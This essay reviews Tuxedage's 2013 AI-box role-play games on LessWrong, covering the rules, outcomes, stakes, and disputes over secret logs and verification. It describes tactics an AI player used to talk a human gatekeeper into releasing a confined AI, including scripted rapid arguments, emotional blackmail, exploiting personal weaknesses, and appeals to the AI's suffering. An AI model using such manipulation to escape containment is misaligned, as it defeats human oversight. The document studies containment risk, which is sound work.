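# Tuxedage's AI-box games of 2013 and what they showed

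## What is the AI-box game, and who had won it before 2013?

The AI-box game, usually called the AI-box experiment, is a role-play for two people over text chat. One, the AI player, pretends to be an artificial intelligence that its makers have shut inside a computer, with the chat as its only link to the world. The AI player wins by persuading the other player, the Gatekeeper, to let the AI out. Otherwise the Gatekeeper wins. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, ran the first two games in 2002 and played the AI both times.

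In 2013 Tuxedage, a user of LessWrong (an online forum about rationality and, in large part, AI risk), played the AI several times and wrote unusually detailed reports of the games. At the end of the year he gave his record as three wins and three losses. Two of his opponents that year were regulars in the forum's IRC chat channel, and the proceeds of one game went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian research non-profit that supports Yudkowsky's work. Tuxedage never published a full chat log, so outsiders know only what the players chose to tell them about his games.

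### The claim under test

AI boxing is the practice of keeping an AI confined, with few and guarded channels to the outside world, as a safety measure. In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore describe the hope that even an AI with hostile aims will do no harm if it cannot act on anything. They list the Oracle AI, which only answers questions, as one design. But they count its answers as a risk too, because a person reads them, so containment also depends on that person.

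Yudkowsky disagreed with people who thought this part of the box would hold. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a message to the SL4 mailing list, presents the disagreement as a dialogue. The first speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single channel to the programmers, who keep the AI inside until they are sure it is safe. The second replies that a transhuman AI, one that thinks faster and better than any person, would talk them into releasing it. The first speaker answers that he could just say no, and he can't imagine anything even a transhuman could write that would change his mind. So the second speaker offers to play the AI for two hours and to pay him $10 if he still hasn't let it out.

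At least one reader of the list, Michael Wiik, called the idea ridiculous and asked what such a game could prove. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that people kept telling him they would build an AI and hold it until it convinced them that it was "Friendly", his word for an AI whose aims are safe for humanity. They also told him that nothing it wrote could move them against their will, and the game was meant only to show that this second claim was wrong. Another correspondent, Colin Hales, suggested that if an AI understood its jailer well enough to persuade him to release it, nobody could have confined it to begin with. Yudkowsky mostly agreed. He expected some people to keep arguing for a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, but he thought such plans moot if one could clearly show that the humans could not keep the AI in.

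A human player's win is meant to show something about what a transhuman mind could do. Yudkowsky later argued that people who say "I can't imagine" an argument that would persuade them have learnt only that they haven't found one yet. If another human finds one within two hours, the Gatekeeper was wrong about what text could do to them, and a far more capable AI could presumably find the same argument or something better.

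This makes the test lopsided. A win for the AI player counts against the Gatekeeper's confidence. A loss shows that one particular human failed on one particular evening, which is compatible with a transhuman AI succeeding every time. (It does count against anyone who thinks that people in general are easy to talk round.)

Datawitch, a much later Gatekeeper, explained in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* how much weaker the human player is than a real AI would be. The player isn't superintelligent and can't slip away over a network, and the Gatekeeper need only last two hours, whereas guarding a real AI would be a full-time job. Readers of that post objected that the Gatekeeper knows no dangerous machine will go free, and so has much less reason to resist. Even so, I think the game still tests one form of the claim Yudkowsky originally targeted, that no words could *ever*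 make someone type the release, though it doesn't test the narrower claim that they would hold firm with the world at stake.

### The standard rules

The players in the first two games agreed on only two terms, secrecy and a two-hour minimum. After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol on his website, which became the standard rules that later players call his ruleset. He says he had voluntarily followed the rules for the AI player in both games, and wished he had thought to specify the rules for the Gatekeeper.

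Before a game, the players announce in a public forum that they will play. They also name the handicap, the sum the AI player will pay if the Gatekeeper doesn't let the AI out. They then meet in a private chat channel for a minimum time fixed in advance. Yudkowsky advises the AI player to ask for at least two hours, since typing may take longer than people expect.

The handicap is the only real money or material gain the rules allow. The AI player may not offer the Gatekeeper $100 after the game, get a friend to offer it, or arrange real threats. Within the story, the AI can do almost anything, including promise unlimited wealth, threaten, lie, or pretend to be honest, and the Gatekeeper has no way of checking. Even a telephone call outside the game, in which the AI player swears to be telling the truth, may be a tactic. If something happens in real life that requires the two to trust each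 other, the AI player can always concede.

The AI player also decides what is true within the fiction. If the Gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can say "here it is", and both players must treat the cure as real. The Gatekeeper cannot report that he tested it and all the patients died. If he wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. If he inspects the AI's source code, the AI player tells him what he finds there. These rules stop a Gatekeeper from winning by setting tasks that nobody could simulate in a chat window. He can still accept that the cure works and refuse to let the AI out.

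The Gatekeeper's duties are few. He must go on talking to the AI until the minimum time is up, so he can't walk off and listen to music, and he can't declare at the start that he will destroy the hardware the moment the AI argues for its freedom. He plays someone who knows the AI project well and who has both the power and the recognised right to release the AI. He decides alone. He may quote the advice of imaginary friends and ask the AI to refute it, but he may not consult real ones. (A real AI might instead talk round a night janitor with a phone, which Yudkowsky set aside as a different question.)

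Within those limits he can resist however he likes. He can use good or bad arguments, refuse to be convinced for no reason, or drop out of character and remind himself that he is chatting with a person online. The rules require him to talk but are rather vague about how much attention he must pay. Tuxedage complained that a Gatekeeper could type "k" after every message without considering any of it, and he later wrote his own variant of the rules to stop this.

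To win, the AI player must get the Gatekeeper to knowingly agree to let the AI out. Suppose the AI player writes, "Here are the plans for a machine that will clean the oceans. Please build it," and the Gatekeeper answers, "Done, it's running." A real AI might have hidden a copy of itself in that machine, but under the standard rules it is still in the box. If the AI player asks what an umpire shouts at a batter after the third strike and the Gatekeeper types, "You are out," that doesn't count either, because he was answering a question about baseball. The AI player wins if the Gatekeeper writes, "All right, you've persuaded me. I'm letting you go," and means it.

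The Gatekeeper must therefore release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. This rule excludes the escapes that a cunning AI would probably try first, and in that respect the game is harder for the AI player than a real escape would be for a boxed AI. Yudkowsky suggested two variants for other people to try. In one, the AI could win by slipping a Trojan horse past the Gatekeeper, and a third party would read the chat to judge whether it had succeeded. In the other, the AI would have to convince a committee.

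The AI player cannot lose before the minimum time is up unless he concedes, and the game may continue after that if the Gatekeeper is willing. The Gatekeeper settles any dispute about the rules. If he releases the AI, he announces it in a public message, with a digital signature if he has one. An AI player who fails to get out sends the message instead. When Wiik suggested that the AI player might just cheat, Yudkowsky replied that the AI player hasn't won until the Gatekeeper writes that he let the AI out. Cheating would therefore need the Gatekeeper's consent, and Yudkowsky thought that getting it would itself show something.

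Neither player reveals anything beyond the outcome unless both agree. Two days after that exchange, when a list member asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky replied that they were still secret and that this was part of the point, because he didn't want readers to look over a transcript and decide that it would never have worked on them. The rule makes results hard to check, and his own page describes them as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

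It also says that the players are trying to settle a disputed question, not to have a fair game. If one side turns out to have no chance at all, Yudkowsky counts that as a legitimate answer.

### Yudkowsky's five games

Nathan Russell, the first Gatekeeper, let the AI out in March 2002, with a handicap of $10. David McFadzean, the second, did the same in July 2002, with a handicap of $20. According to Yudkowsky, McFadzean knew about the first release but thought that one man's giving in proved nothing about what he would do himself. That was a reasonable view before the game, and it is why a second win was worth having.

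These two men were the kind of opponent the game was meant for. Yudkowsky wrote that his policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing as a way to contain a transhuman AI and who said they could not imagine how such an AI would persuade them. Nobody disputed that a transhuman AI could persuade someone who already expected to lose to it, so playing against such a person would not be a useful test.

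Yudkowsky later relaxed the policy, after people began offering him thousands of dollars ($5,000 in the example he gives) if he could persuade them to release the AI. In 2002 the AI player had instead agreed to pay a small sum for failing. Yudkowsky thought these challengers were curious and didn't sincerely believe they could resist a transhuman AI, but the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose it and played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two.

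He then stopped playing because, he said, he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He had made a desperate effort and lost anyway, which left him in a bad state that day and the next. He won three of his five games, and both losses were in games played for high stakes. Five games are too few to show what effect the money had on the results.

He disclosed almost nothing about his method. He denied bribing anyone or breaking the spirit of the game, and said there was no especially clever trick to it and he had done it the hard way.

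### Other games on record

Yudkowsky invited others to play the AI, but very few wanted to. Plenty of people wanted to be the Gatekeeper, which looks like an easy win. lessdazed was one of the few who offered to play the AI, in *ai box role plays*, a LessWrong thread that predates Tuxedage's games. In the same thread, a user called Sly claimed that no human had any chance of getting past him and invited anyone to try. One person accepted but never turned up, though Sly repeatedly waited on Skype until two in the morning over about two weeks.

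lessdazed did get a game, against a Gatekeeper called Normal_Anomaly. They used the standard rules and staked 50 points of karma, the forum's currency of approval. Normal_Anomaly promised in public not to release the AI. He put himself at more than 80% confident that no human could get past him, and more than 30% confident that a transhuman could not. The AI stayed in the box, but the session ended inconclusively. His decision had come to hang on facts about the story that the two had never settled, such as how the AI came to exist and how likely it was to be Friendly at the outset, and they agreed to halve the wager.

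The AI player lost that game but arguably did what Yudkowsky had set out to do, which a table of wins and losses would not show. After the game, given a plausible backstory, Normal_Anomaly's confidence as Gatekeeper had risen slightly to 85% against human players but fallen below 10% against a transhuman AI. He added that he might well have lost if the situation had been real.

When a LessWrong reader asked whether anyone had ever released a transcript, the reply was yes, but only from games the Gatekeeper had won. An AI player who wins has a reason to keep the method private, since publishing it would make it less effective next time. The public therefore had no transcripts to check the AI players' wins against.

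Tuxedage did not know about all of those successes. In the comments on his September 2013 report, *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, he told a reader that as far as he knew, only he and Yudkowsky had ever won as the AI, and he asked anyone who could prove him wrong to do so.

Bloom and Multicore credit Justin Corwin with 26 games, in many of which, though not all, he too persuaded people to release him. His conditions were looser than the standard ones. He set no time limit and approached his Gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. A reader of Tuxedage's report, who warned that his memory was poor, described what is very probably the same series. He recalled that the AI player had played several kinds of AI, including wholly honest ones, and that everyone had let him out except a fundamentalist Christian woman who thought the whole field of AI immoral.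 Another reader matched this account to a message in the SL4 archive for July 2002, the month Yudkowsky published his rules.

The second correction, which is closer to what Tuxedage had in mind, came from a commenter who linked to a record of another win by an AI player, under the standard rules and some time before the September report. The winner had been confident of success, and the commenter, who hinted that he might be that player, called this overconfidence despite the result. Tuxedage said that he had searched hard for such a case and missed it, and he added the link to his comment. He was glad to learn of another winner, but disappointed that the player had left no account of how he thought about the game.

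## What happened in Tuxedage's games?

### A loss as the AI and a win as Gatekeeper

Tuxedage first played the AI against MixedNuts, also known as LeoTal, and reported the game on LessWrong on 21 January 2013. They used the standard rules, and MixedNuts kept the AI in the box. SoundLogic, a later opponent, said the game lasted six hours. MixedNuts did not find it easy. He had expected a battle of wits for bragging rights, and said afterwards that this was entirely the wrong way to look at it. He already knew about the weakness Tuxedage targeted, but he had never thought it would matter in the game, so he had no defence ready.

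After the loss, Tuxedage declared that he would never play again. He was still convinced that it was "ridiculously easy" for the AI to get out, or at least much easier than most people assume. His loss undercut that claim, and in September he wrote that he had needed a victory to back it up.

By then he had played twice more, about seven months after the first game. In one of these games he was the Gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider, a regular in the LessWrong chat channel who thought an AI could easily escape and wanted to test this. They used the standard rules again, and Tuxedage did not prepare. About halfway through, he began to wonder whether he could do more than wait for the clock to run out, and he started trying to persuade the AI to stay in its box. Fjoelsvider conceded after 80 minutes of a possible two hours, when they had written 7,066 words.

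### The Tuxedage rules

After his first two games, Tuxedage wrote his variant of the rules to stop Gatekeepers from just replying "k". Under the Tuxedage rules, the Gatekeeper must read, consider and answer what the AI player writes, though he can still refuse to let the AI out. He may not look at Facebook, chat with other people or do anything else during the game.

Tuxedage banned multitasking because he had found that it broke immersion, the degree to which a Gatekeeper reacts to the fiction as if it were real. His later accounts of his games show how much he relied on immersion.

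In the comments on Tuxedage's report, readers argued over whether the change was fair. One objected that any sensible procedure for guarding an AI would make things harder for the AI, so the game shouldn't make them easier. Another replied that nobody would build an AI in a box and then ignore it. A third suggested that the Gatekeeper should have to read everything but could stay silent or say that he didn't want to talk about it. The Tuxedage rules require him both to read and to reply. A real Gatekeeper would presumably have to read what the AI wrote, since the AI would otherwise be useless, but it is less obvious why he should have to reply before he has finished thinking.

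Tuxedage conceded that he had designed the rules to help the AI player slightly, by removing the Gatekeeper's worst techniques. He believed he could also have won his next game under the standard rules, though he thought they would very slightly lower his chances against other opponents. SoundLogic, who lost that game, didn't think the change had made much difference either, because he was too curious to ignore what the AI had to say.

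### The win against SoundLogic

SoundLogic was another regular in the chat channel. Tuxedage described him as a stranger and an experienced Gatekeeper who had won every game he had played. SoundLogic wanted to play because he couldn't imagine what kind of argument might persuade him, which he saw as a gap in his knowledge. This time the Gatekeeper put up the money, offering $20 for the game and another $40 if the AI got out.

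The offer persuaded Tuxedage to break his vow, and he prepared at length. He found out what he could about SoundLogic's personality and reasoning, partly from other people. For instance, he wanted to know SoundLogic's views on AI and whether he was a utilitarian (someone who judges acts by how much they add to overall well-being), and if so, what kind. Readers later asked how much of the argument he had tailored to SoundLogic, and he answered only "High".

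He then spent a few hours brainstorming and wrote a script of 30 to 40 approaches. They ranged from logical argument to pleading, demands and emotional blackmail, and they included what he called "basilisks", LessWrong slang for ideas that harm the people who think about them. He estimated how long each approach would take and reckoned he could fit in seven or eight at most. He ordered them so that each would strengthen the others, and kept the best for last.

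Tuxedage has never published his arguments, but he did explain why he wanted a script. He meant to put arguments and contradictions to SoundLogic too quickly for SoundLogic to consider them carefully, which he compared to speed chess. With the script ready, he didn't have to stop and think. He said the duty to reply, which he had added to the rules, helped with this tactic. That is slightly at odds with his view that he would have won without it.

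Tuxedage was so nervous during the game that his palms sweated and he had trouble typing at full speed. About halfway through, he dropped an approach that was working and replaced it with one he made up on the spot. SoundLogic later said that he had been close to giving in, and that the improvised argument had destroyed the immersion built up until then. Tuxedage had to recover in the time that remained, but SoundLogic eventually let the AI out. Tuxedage never needed the approaches he had been saving for last.

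He was glad he hadn't used them. They didn't break the rules, but even thinking about them made him uncomfortable. When he described one to SoundLogic after the game, SoundLogic said it would have worked if done properly, and would have left him seriously upset with Tuxedage for a long time.

SoundLogic thought the game well worth $40. He had expected less cleverness and less manipulation, and most of his admiration came later, when he could look at the plan from outside. When a reader of Tuxedage's report asked whether he endorsed his decision to release the AI, he was unsure at first and said his view in a week or so would be more interesting. After more thought, he said he didn't. He also rejected the suggestion that it had been a momentary lapse, since the state of mind had lasted quite a while, and proposed calling it a "let the AI out of the box phase". On that description, Tuxedage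 got the release by keeping him in a certain frame of mind for long enough, rather than by giving him a lasting reason to release an AI.

### The loss to Alexei

The September report brought Tuxedage more challenges than he wanted. He decided to accept a few to find out whether he had beaten SoundLogic by skill or luck, and he chose the two players who offered the most money.

One opponent was Alexei, who had called the AI players' wins "weak sauce" in the comments and couldn't see why Gatekeepers found it so hard to say no. Tuxedage hesitated because he knew Alexei a little and had a policy of playing only strangers, for fear of ruining friendships. He agreed because of the stakes and because he thought Alexei would be interesting to play. Tuxedage gives the terms as $300 to play and $750 if he won, with the winnings going to MIRI. His advertised price at the time was $300 plus $450 for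 a win, so the $750 is probably the total. Alexei pointed out that he gave money to MIRI anyway, which would make losing that much hurt less.

Once he had money at stake, Alexei took the game more seriously. He spent the week and a half before it studying the rules, and worried that the AI player could exploit a loophole by announcing a mathematical algorithm that compelled the Gatekeeper to open the box. This fear looks exaggerated, since the standard rules count only a voluntary release. He had better reason to worry about the backstory. He realised that he might feel bound to release an AI if its makers had taken extraordinary care over its safety, and the standard rules let the AI player declare that they had.

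The two of them tried out various extra rules. In one version, the AI was a computer that the Gatekeeper had found in the desert, with no competent organisation behind it. The additions grew into what Tuxedage called a "monstrous web", so he agreed instead to a single amendment that let the Gatekeeper, rather than the AI player, decide what was true in the fictional world. The other Tuxedage rules stayed in force.

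This was a large concession, because Alexei could now veto any argument that rested on a fact about the story. If the AI argues that 150,000 people die each day it stays locked up, the Gatekeeper normally has to find an answer or refuse in spite of it. Alexei could reply that nobody dies in the story's world. He could also declare that the AI's makers had ignored safety altogether, so it was almost certainly dangerous.

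The game lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words, and Alexei kept the AI in. He said that he had come close to losing a couple of times, even with the amendment, and that Tuxedage had used strategies he had never considered despite his research. He now thought that a good AI player could win, and that he would have lost under the original rules. His challenge had rested on the idea that if he couldn't imagine a persuasive argument, none would probably persuade him. He now called this a terrible way to estimate the odds.

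Tuxedage thought he had played better than in either of his earlier games as the AI, and had put more work into this one. He blamed the loss first on misreading Alexei's personality. He knew that Alexei was a utilitarian with strong feelings about friendly AI, and he had relied too much on that. Knowing each other also helped Alexei, who was more familiar with Tuxedage's methods.

Tuxedage also attributed his loss to a lack of time. Alexei had to leave when the agreed time ended, although the rules let an AI player continue for as long as the Gatekeeper is willing to talk. Tuxedage had approaches left to try and thought he would plausibly have won with another hour or two. That may be true, but any AI player who runs out of time could say the same. He decided to require future opponents to keep at least four hours free. He also called the amendment a mistake, but refused to use it as an excuse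 because he had accepted it believing it would barely reduce his chances.

### The loss to an anonymous Gatekeeper

The other high bidder has remained anonymous. He played for the same stakes, under the Tuxedage rules without the amendment. The game lasted five hours and ran to about 17,000 words. He wanted to confirm that winning was trivial for someone like him, and to understand how anyone had failed.

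He could draw on a good deal of published advice. In the report on the SoundLogic game, Tuxedage had told Gatekeepers to commit in advance to keeping the AI in, whatever happened. Tuxedage also said they should ask their own questions, not let the AI set the pace, and suppress any sympathy for the AI or the person playing it. They could answer hard questions half-heartedly, be illogical, or drop out of character. The report had also revealed how heavily Tuxedage depended on a script.

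The anonymous Gatekeeper planned to take nothing very seriously and to steer the conversation towards subjects that he knew wouldn't affect him. According to Tuxedage, he also used what he knew about the script to trick Tuxedage into the wrong approaches. Tuxedage had assumed that Gatekeepers were passive and cared more about learning something than about winning, so he had no plan for one who would deceive him. In his report, he writes in one place that he caught on halfway through the game and in another that he caught on near the end. He then dropped what he was doing and made statements that the Gatekeeper couldn't bring himself to walk away from, to keep the game going past its minimum time. But his approaches built on one another, and the later ones were weaker because the immersion was gone.

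Even so, the game was harder than the Gatekeeper had expected. His plan worked for a long time, until Tuxedage found a way to make him care about the discussion. The Gatekeeper called this a major and creative exploit, and said only that it involved no real threat to him. From then on he had to think about the arguments, and he saw a significant chance that he would give in. He recognised what Tuxedage was doing just before it was too late.

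He thought there was a large chance he would have lost if Tuxedage hadn't written so much about his earlier games. Tuxedage agreed that his own hints had made him lose. He didn't regret publishing them, but he expected the odds to be against him from then on, because any intelligent opponent could now recognise some of his surprises. If they are right, Tuxedage succeeded against SoundLogic partly because SoundLogic didn't know what to expect, and a Gatekeeper can partly make up for that by reading about earlier games.

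### The later wins and the final count

At the end of September Tuxedage had no plans to play again, but on 14 October he announced on LessWrong that he had played the AI against DEA7TH over Skype and won. He wrote no full report this time, because many people had told him that he gave too much away. He also posted the announcement as a reply to a reader, apparently DEA7TH, who thought a competent human player was very unlikely to beat them. The reader had offered to help the AI player by supplying information about their own personality and taking an active part in the conversation. If DEA7TH kept to that offer, Tuxedage had much less research to do than before.

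By 30 December Tuxedage had won another game, against a Gatekeeper who wished to remain anonymous, and he gave his record as three wins and three losses.

| Reported (2013) | Tuxedage's role | Opponent | Rules | Stakes | Length | Result for Tuxedage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January | AI | MixedNuts (LeoTal) | Standard | Bragging rights | About 6 hours, according to SoundLogic | Loss |
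| By 5 September | Gatekeeper | Fjoelsvider | Standard | None mentioned | 1 hour 20 minutes; 7,066 words | Win by concession |
| By 5 September | AI | SoundLogic | Tuxedage | $20 to play, $40 more for a win | Not given | Win |
| 27 September | AI | Alexei | Tuxedage, but the Gatekeeper decides the facts of the story | $300 to play, $750 for a win | 2 hours 30 minutes; about 13,000 words | Loss |
| 27 September | AI | Anonymous | Tuxedage | $300 to play, $750 for a win | 5 hours; about 17,000 words | Loss |
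| 14 October | AI | DEA7TH | Not given | Not given | Not given | Win |
| By 30 December | AI | Anonymous | Not given | Not given | Not given | Win |

The table has four wins and three losses, one win more than Tuxedage claimed. The extra win is almost certainly the game against Fjoelsvider. Tuxedage counted it in early September, when he announced that he had "won twice", although he had escaped from the box only once. By the end of the month he had stopped counting it, and wrote of "all four games" when he had played five, which makes sense only if he meant his games as the AI. The December figure fits the same method, with wins over SoundLogic, DEA7TH and the last anonymous player, and losses to MixedNuts, Alexei and the first anonymous player. Tuxedage doesn't explain this, and his updates are confusing if added up: one loss, then two wins, then two more of each.

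The last game is the most obscure. It took place sometime between mid-October and 30 December. Tuxedage wrote that he had won "a second game" against a Gatekeeper who wished to remain anonymous. The phrase might mean a second win since September or a rematch with the man who had beaten him.

### What the games cost the players

Tuxedage repeatedly said he hated playing the AI. The January loss put him in frustrating and strange states of mind. Losing to Alexei felt worse because he had tried harder, and it affected him for days. He thought that trying to damage Alexei's psyche had left him open to damage himself. He cared about ethics, and he said that planning without regard to them trained him to think in very unpleasant ways. Some of the tactics he invented disgusted him, though the rules allowed them.

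The Gatekeepers' accounts are more mixed. MixedNuts called the January game emotionally wrecking, though probably worse for Tuxedage than for himself, and he didn't expect to play Gatekeeper again soon. By September he had won a second game as Gatekeeper and was asking for more opponents. After the game with SoundLogic, Tuxedage spent nearly as long as the game had lasted making sure SoundLogic was all right and talking it over with him. Alexei enjoyed his game very much. One reader of Tuxedage's report was baffled that a text chat in an openly fictional game could upset anyone so badly. Another replied that strong players win by finding personal information about the Gatekeeper and using it against him, which would explain why knowing the game was fictional didn't protect people.

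Tuxedage used fees to discourage people from playing him. After beating SoundLogic he asked $150 to play and another $150 if he won, then raised this to $300 and $450 when he received many offers. After the two September losses he asked $3,000 to play and another $3,000 if he won, and said he hoped nobody would agree. He played at least two more games that year and hasn't said whether those opponents paid.

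## How much can the reports prove?

### Checking that the games took place

Some readers doubted that Tuxedage's games had happened as he described. One told him that he was more likely than not lying, because he wanted people to worry about Gatekeepers failing and so had a motive to invent things. Another, who knew him from the chat channel, put the odds against fabrication at 100,000 to 1 or more. Someone else reasonably asked how anyone could justify such odds, even about a close friend.

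Tuxedage had expected readers to suspect collusion, and in his report on the SoundLogic game he argued that he and SoundLogic could hardly have colluded. They had been strangers, the regulars in the chat channel had seen them set the game up, and SoundLogic lost $40 by giving in. The money went to MIRI so that nobody could claim Tuxedage had secretly returned it. He also let MixedNuts read the log, and MixedNuts confirmed in the comments that the game had followed the rules. Later that month Alexei did the same for the game against the first anonymous Gatekeeper.

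These checks are some evidence that the games were real. If the SoundLogic game was a fake, either MixedNuts joined in the lie or the two players staged a long conversation good enough to fool a man who had sat through six hours of Tuxedage's real play. But while a log reader can confirm that the Gatekeeper typed the release and that nobody offered him money in the chat, he can't tell whether the players had made a deal somewhere else. The two readers weren't outsiders either, since both had played against Tuxedage, and he called MixedNuts only a "sorta independent authority". The donation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a Gatekeeper who gives to MIRI anyway gives up little if he loses the game.

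The checks also cover only one of Tuxedage's three wins. Alexei vouched for a game that Tuxedage lost, and few people would bother to fake a loss. The win over SoundLogic had a log reader, but Tuxedage announced the other two wins in a few sentences and mentioned no log reader for either. DEA7TH, his opponent in one of them, is at least a named user who could have contradicted him. The last opponent is anonymous, so that win rests on Tuxedage's word alone.

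Some readers had a subtler suspicion, about Yudkowsky as well as Tuxedage. They suspected that the AI player might get the Gatekeeper to agree that AI is frightening, point out that a win for the AI would make more people worry about it, and ask him to pretend to lose. One of Tuxedage's readers thought this idea had been clever when only one AI player had won, but that it now required a conspiracy. A sceptic replied that it didn't, because SoundLogic might just have been a bad Gatekeeper, in which case his defeat did not clear Yudkowsky of the suspicion.

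MixedNuts had also verified that Tuxedage used no tactic against the spirit of the game, and asking the Gatekeeper to lose for the cause would surely have been such a tactic. SoundLogic may still have given in more easily because he didn't mind the result. A commenter on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* proposed a better check. A trusted third party would read the log and answer a few pointed questions, such as whether the Gatekeeper gave in to spread the word about AI safety. MixedNuts and Alexei vouched for the rules and the spirit of the game, but published no answer to that question.

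### The argument over secret logs

Publishing the logs would settle some of this, but Tuxedage refused because, like Yudkowsky, he expected people to say the winning argument would never have worked on them. One of his readers replied that the AI player would have tried something else on a different Gatekeeper.

He had other reasons as well. He confirmed that publication might harm the players, for instance by exposing the Gatekeeper's personal weaknesses. Similarly, one of the players in the game that datawitch lost to Ra in 2024 (the comment doesn't make clear which player) had said many things they wouldn't want posted, and thought the conversation would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy. A Gatekeeper who knows that the log will appear online also has more reason to hold out, since he doesn't want to be known as the person who let the AI out.

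The best reply came from a reader of the September report, who said he didn't care whether an argument would work on him. He could easily admit that it might work on somebody else, and he thought every new example of a successful argument made it look less wise to put any human in the gatekeeper's position. He compared this to dictatorship. People accept that power corrupts and oppose giving anyone absolute power, even if each privately thinks he would be an exception. Another reader suggested, less charitably, that Tuxedage was embarrassed by how weak his arguments were.

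Readers offered $100 on top of the stakes for a published win, or $20 for a private look at the SoundLogic log. Tuxedage declined. SoundLogic said he would consider $1,000 and a promise of secrecy, if Tuxedage agreed.

There is one good test of who was right. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) reported a win as the AI under the Tuxedage rules and published the log with the consent of the Gatekeeper, Tarwedge, a regular partner in online role-play. The AI's main argument was that confining a thinking being with almost no contact with the world is cruel and will eventually damage its mind. Its makers could undo the damage by restoring it from a backup, so the AI began to wonder aloud whether they had already done so, and begged Tarwedge to say that it was the first copy.

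A third party, Alexandra Surdina, reviewed the session and counted it as a win. Her one reservation was that the players had agreed beforehand that competent people had built the AI, which may have made Tarwedge more inclined to trust it. The players had to reconstruct part of the log from memory, because pinkgothic forgot to record the session and Tarwedge's computer restarted.

Even so, it shows that Tarwedge released the AI after two hours and 32 minutes, two minutes past the agreed time, which a bare announcement of the win would not have revealed. He then remarked that he hadn't thought to look at the clock. The win is valid, since the game may run on while the Gatekeeper keeps talking, but Tarwedge could have won by checking the time.

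pinkgothic's readers reacted much as Yudkowsky and Tuxedage had predicted, but they didn't draw the conclusion that the two men feared. The most popular comment said that its writer, if worried about an unfriendly AI, would never have done what Tarwedge did. It went on to say that the log showed "very convincingly" what would happen with a boxed AI, because somebody would let it out. Another reader still couldn't believe the result, but accepted that the game was real, which he said he didn't do for games with secret logs. A third raised his estimate that a sane person of average intelligence would release an AI from low to very high. These are a handful of comments from people already interested in the subject. Still, they favour publication. (pinkgothic had assumed that Yudkowsky would object, and learnt by email that this was a misreading.)

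### The games that nobody reports

Other people have kept playing, and besides the wins by pinkgothic and Ra, LessWrong has reports of AI players who lost. One lost to an anonymous Gatekeeper who, according to the AI player, found the game uninteresting. Another forfeited to a user called DaemonicSigil.

A count of such posts would probably overstate how often the AI gets out, because a win for the AI is surprising and so makes a better post. One reader of datawitch's post had once won as Gatekeeper without reporting it, and he wondered how many people never report a win they consider predictable. Another reader had easily won against a friend in about 2015 and mentioned it only in that thread. This bias doesn't affect Tuxedage's own record much, since he reported his losses at greater length than his later wins.

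### Do outside stakes protect the Gatekeeper?

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, let the AI out in Yudkowsky's third game. He later told Yudkowsky that he had intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see the methods. He thought that Yudkowsky couldn't win against anyone with a real motive outside the game, whether money or status, and that Yudkowsky had become overconfident after their game. Yudkowsky lost his next two games. Tuxedage then beat SoundLogic for $40 and lost twice when the stakes rose to hundreds of dollars, so a reader understandably concluded that large sums reduce the AI player's chances to zero.

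Fisher's exact test gives a rough idea of how strong this pattern is. It calculates the probability that at least this many of the wins would fall among the low-stakes games if the stakes made no difference. The result depends on which games one includes and how one sorts them. Yudkowsky counted all three of his later games as high-stakes, though neither he nor Shulman gave the sum for the third.

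| Games counted | AI wins at low stakes | AI wins at high stakes | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's five, SoundLogic, Alexei, first anonymous Gatekeeper | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 0.07 |
| The same, plus MixedNuts (low) | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 0.17 |
| The same, plus both late-2013 wins, if low | 5 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 0.07 |
| The same, plus both late-2013 wins, if high | 3 of 4 | 3 of 7 | 0.35 |

There is no good reason to leave out MixedNuts, who played for bragging rights and won, so 0.17 is the fairer figure for the games with known stakes, though it is weak evidence. The two late wins could move it either way, because their stakes are unknown. If those opponents paid the $3,000 fees that Tuxedage was then advertising, he won twice at the highest stakes of his career, which would count heavily against Shulman's view. If they played for nothing, the wins would slightly support it.

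One could also argue that Shulman's game belongs with the low-stakes ones, because he had decided not to care about the money. With MixedNuts included and the late wins left out, the AI then wins four of five low-stakes games and none of four high-stakes ones, and p falls to 0.04. But this classifies a game by what the loser said afterwards about his motives, which makes the theory very hard to refute.

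Yudkowsky's games also can't test the theory independently, because they suggested it. Without them, only four games have known stakes. Tuxedage won one of the two at low stakes and neither of the two at high stakes. Chance would produce a split at least that favourable to the theory half the time. Both high-stakes losses also have other explanations. Alexei could decide the facts of the story, and the anonymous Gatekeeper had studied Tuxedage's reports.

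datawitch's post drew a more direct challenge. One reader offered to play Gatekeeper at ten to one, with at least $10,000 of his own money against $1,000 of the AI player's. That is a good bet, on average, for anyone with more than one chance in eleven of getting out. A second reader made a similar offer, and nobody in the thread accepted either. This fits Shulman's view. It also fits a world in which few people have $1,000 to spare and want to spend hours attacking a stranger's mind.

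### Six games against unusual people

Tuxedage's record is too short to show whether the win against SoundLogic came from skill or luck. Alexei was sure it was skill, since the other AI players he had read about played badly or hardly tried. But if Tuxedage had the same chance of winning every game, three wins in six would be compatible with any chance from about 12% to 88% (the exact 95% confidence interval). Adding Yudkowsky's three wins in five only narrows this to between 23% and 83%, and it combines two people with different methods.

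The games didn't all have the same chance of success, because the rules changed, Tuxedage gained experience, and his opponents could read about his earlier games. One genuine win is enough to show that a human can sometimes persuade a confident Gatekeeper to let the AI out, but these differences matter a great deal for any estimate of how often that happens.

The Gatekeepers were also far from a random sample. When SoundLogic said that curiosity would have made it hard for him to ignore the AI, a reader replied that people without curiosity seem unlikely to play this game, let alone pay to, and SoundLogic agreed. Curious Gatekeepers are probably easier targets, since they want to hear what comes next. But Tuxedage chose his September opponents by highest bid, which favours people who are confident of winning and take the game seriously. It is unclear which effect is larger.

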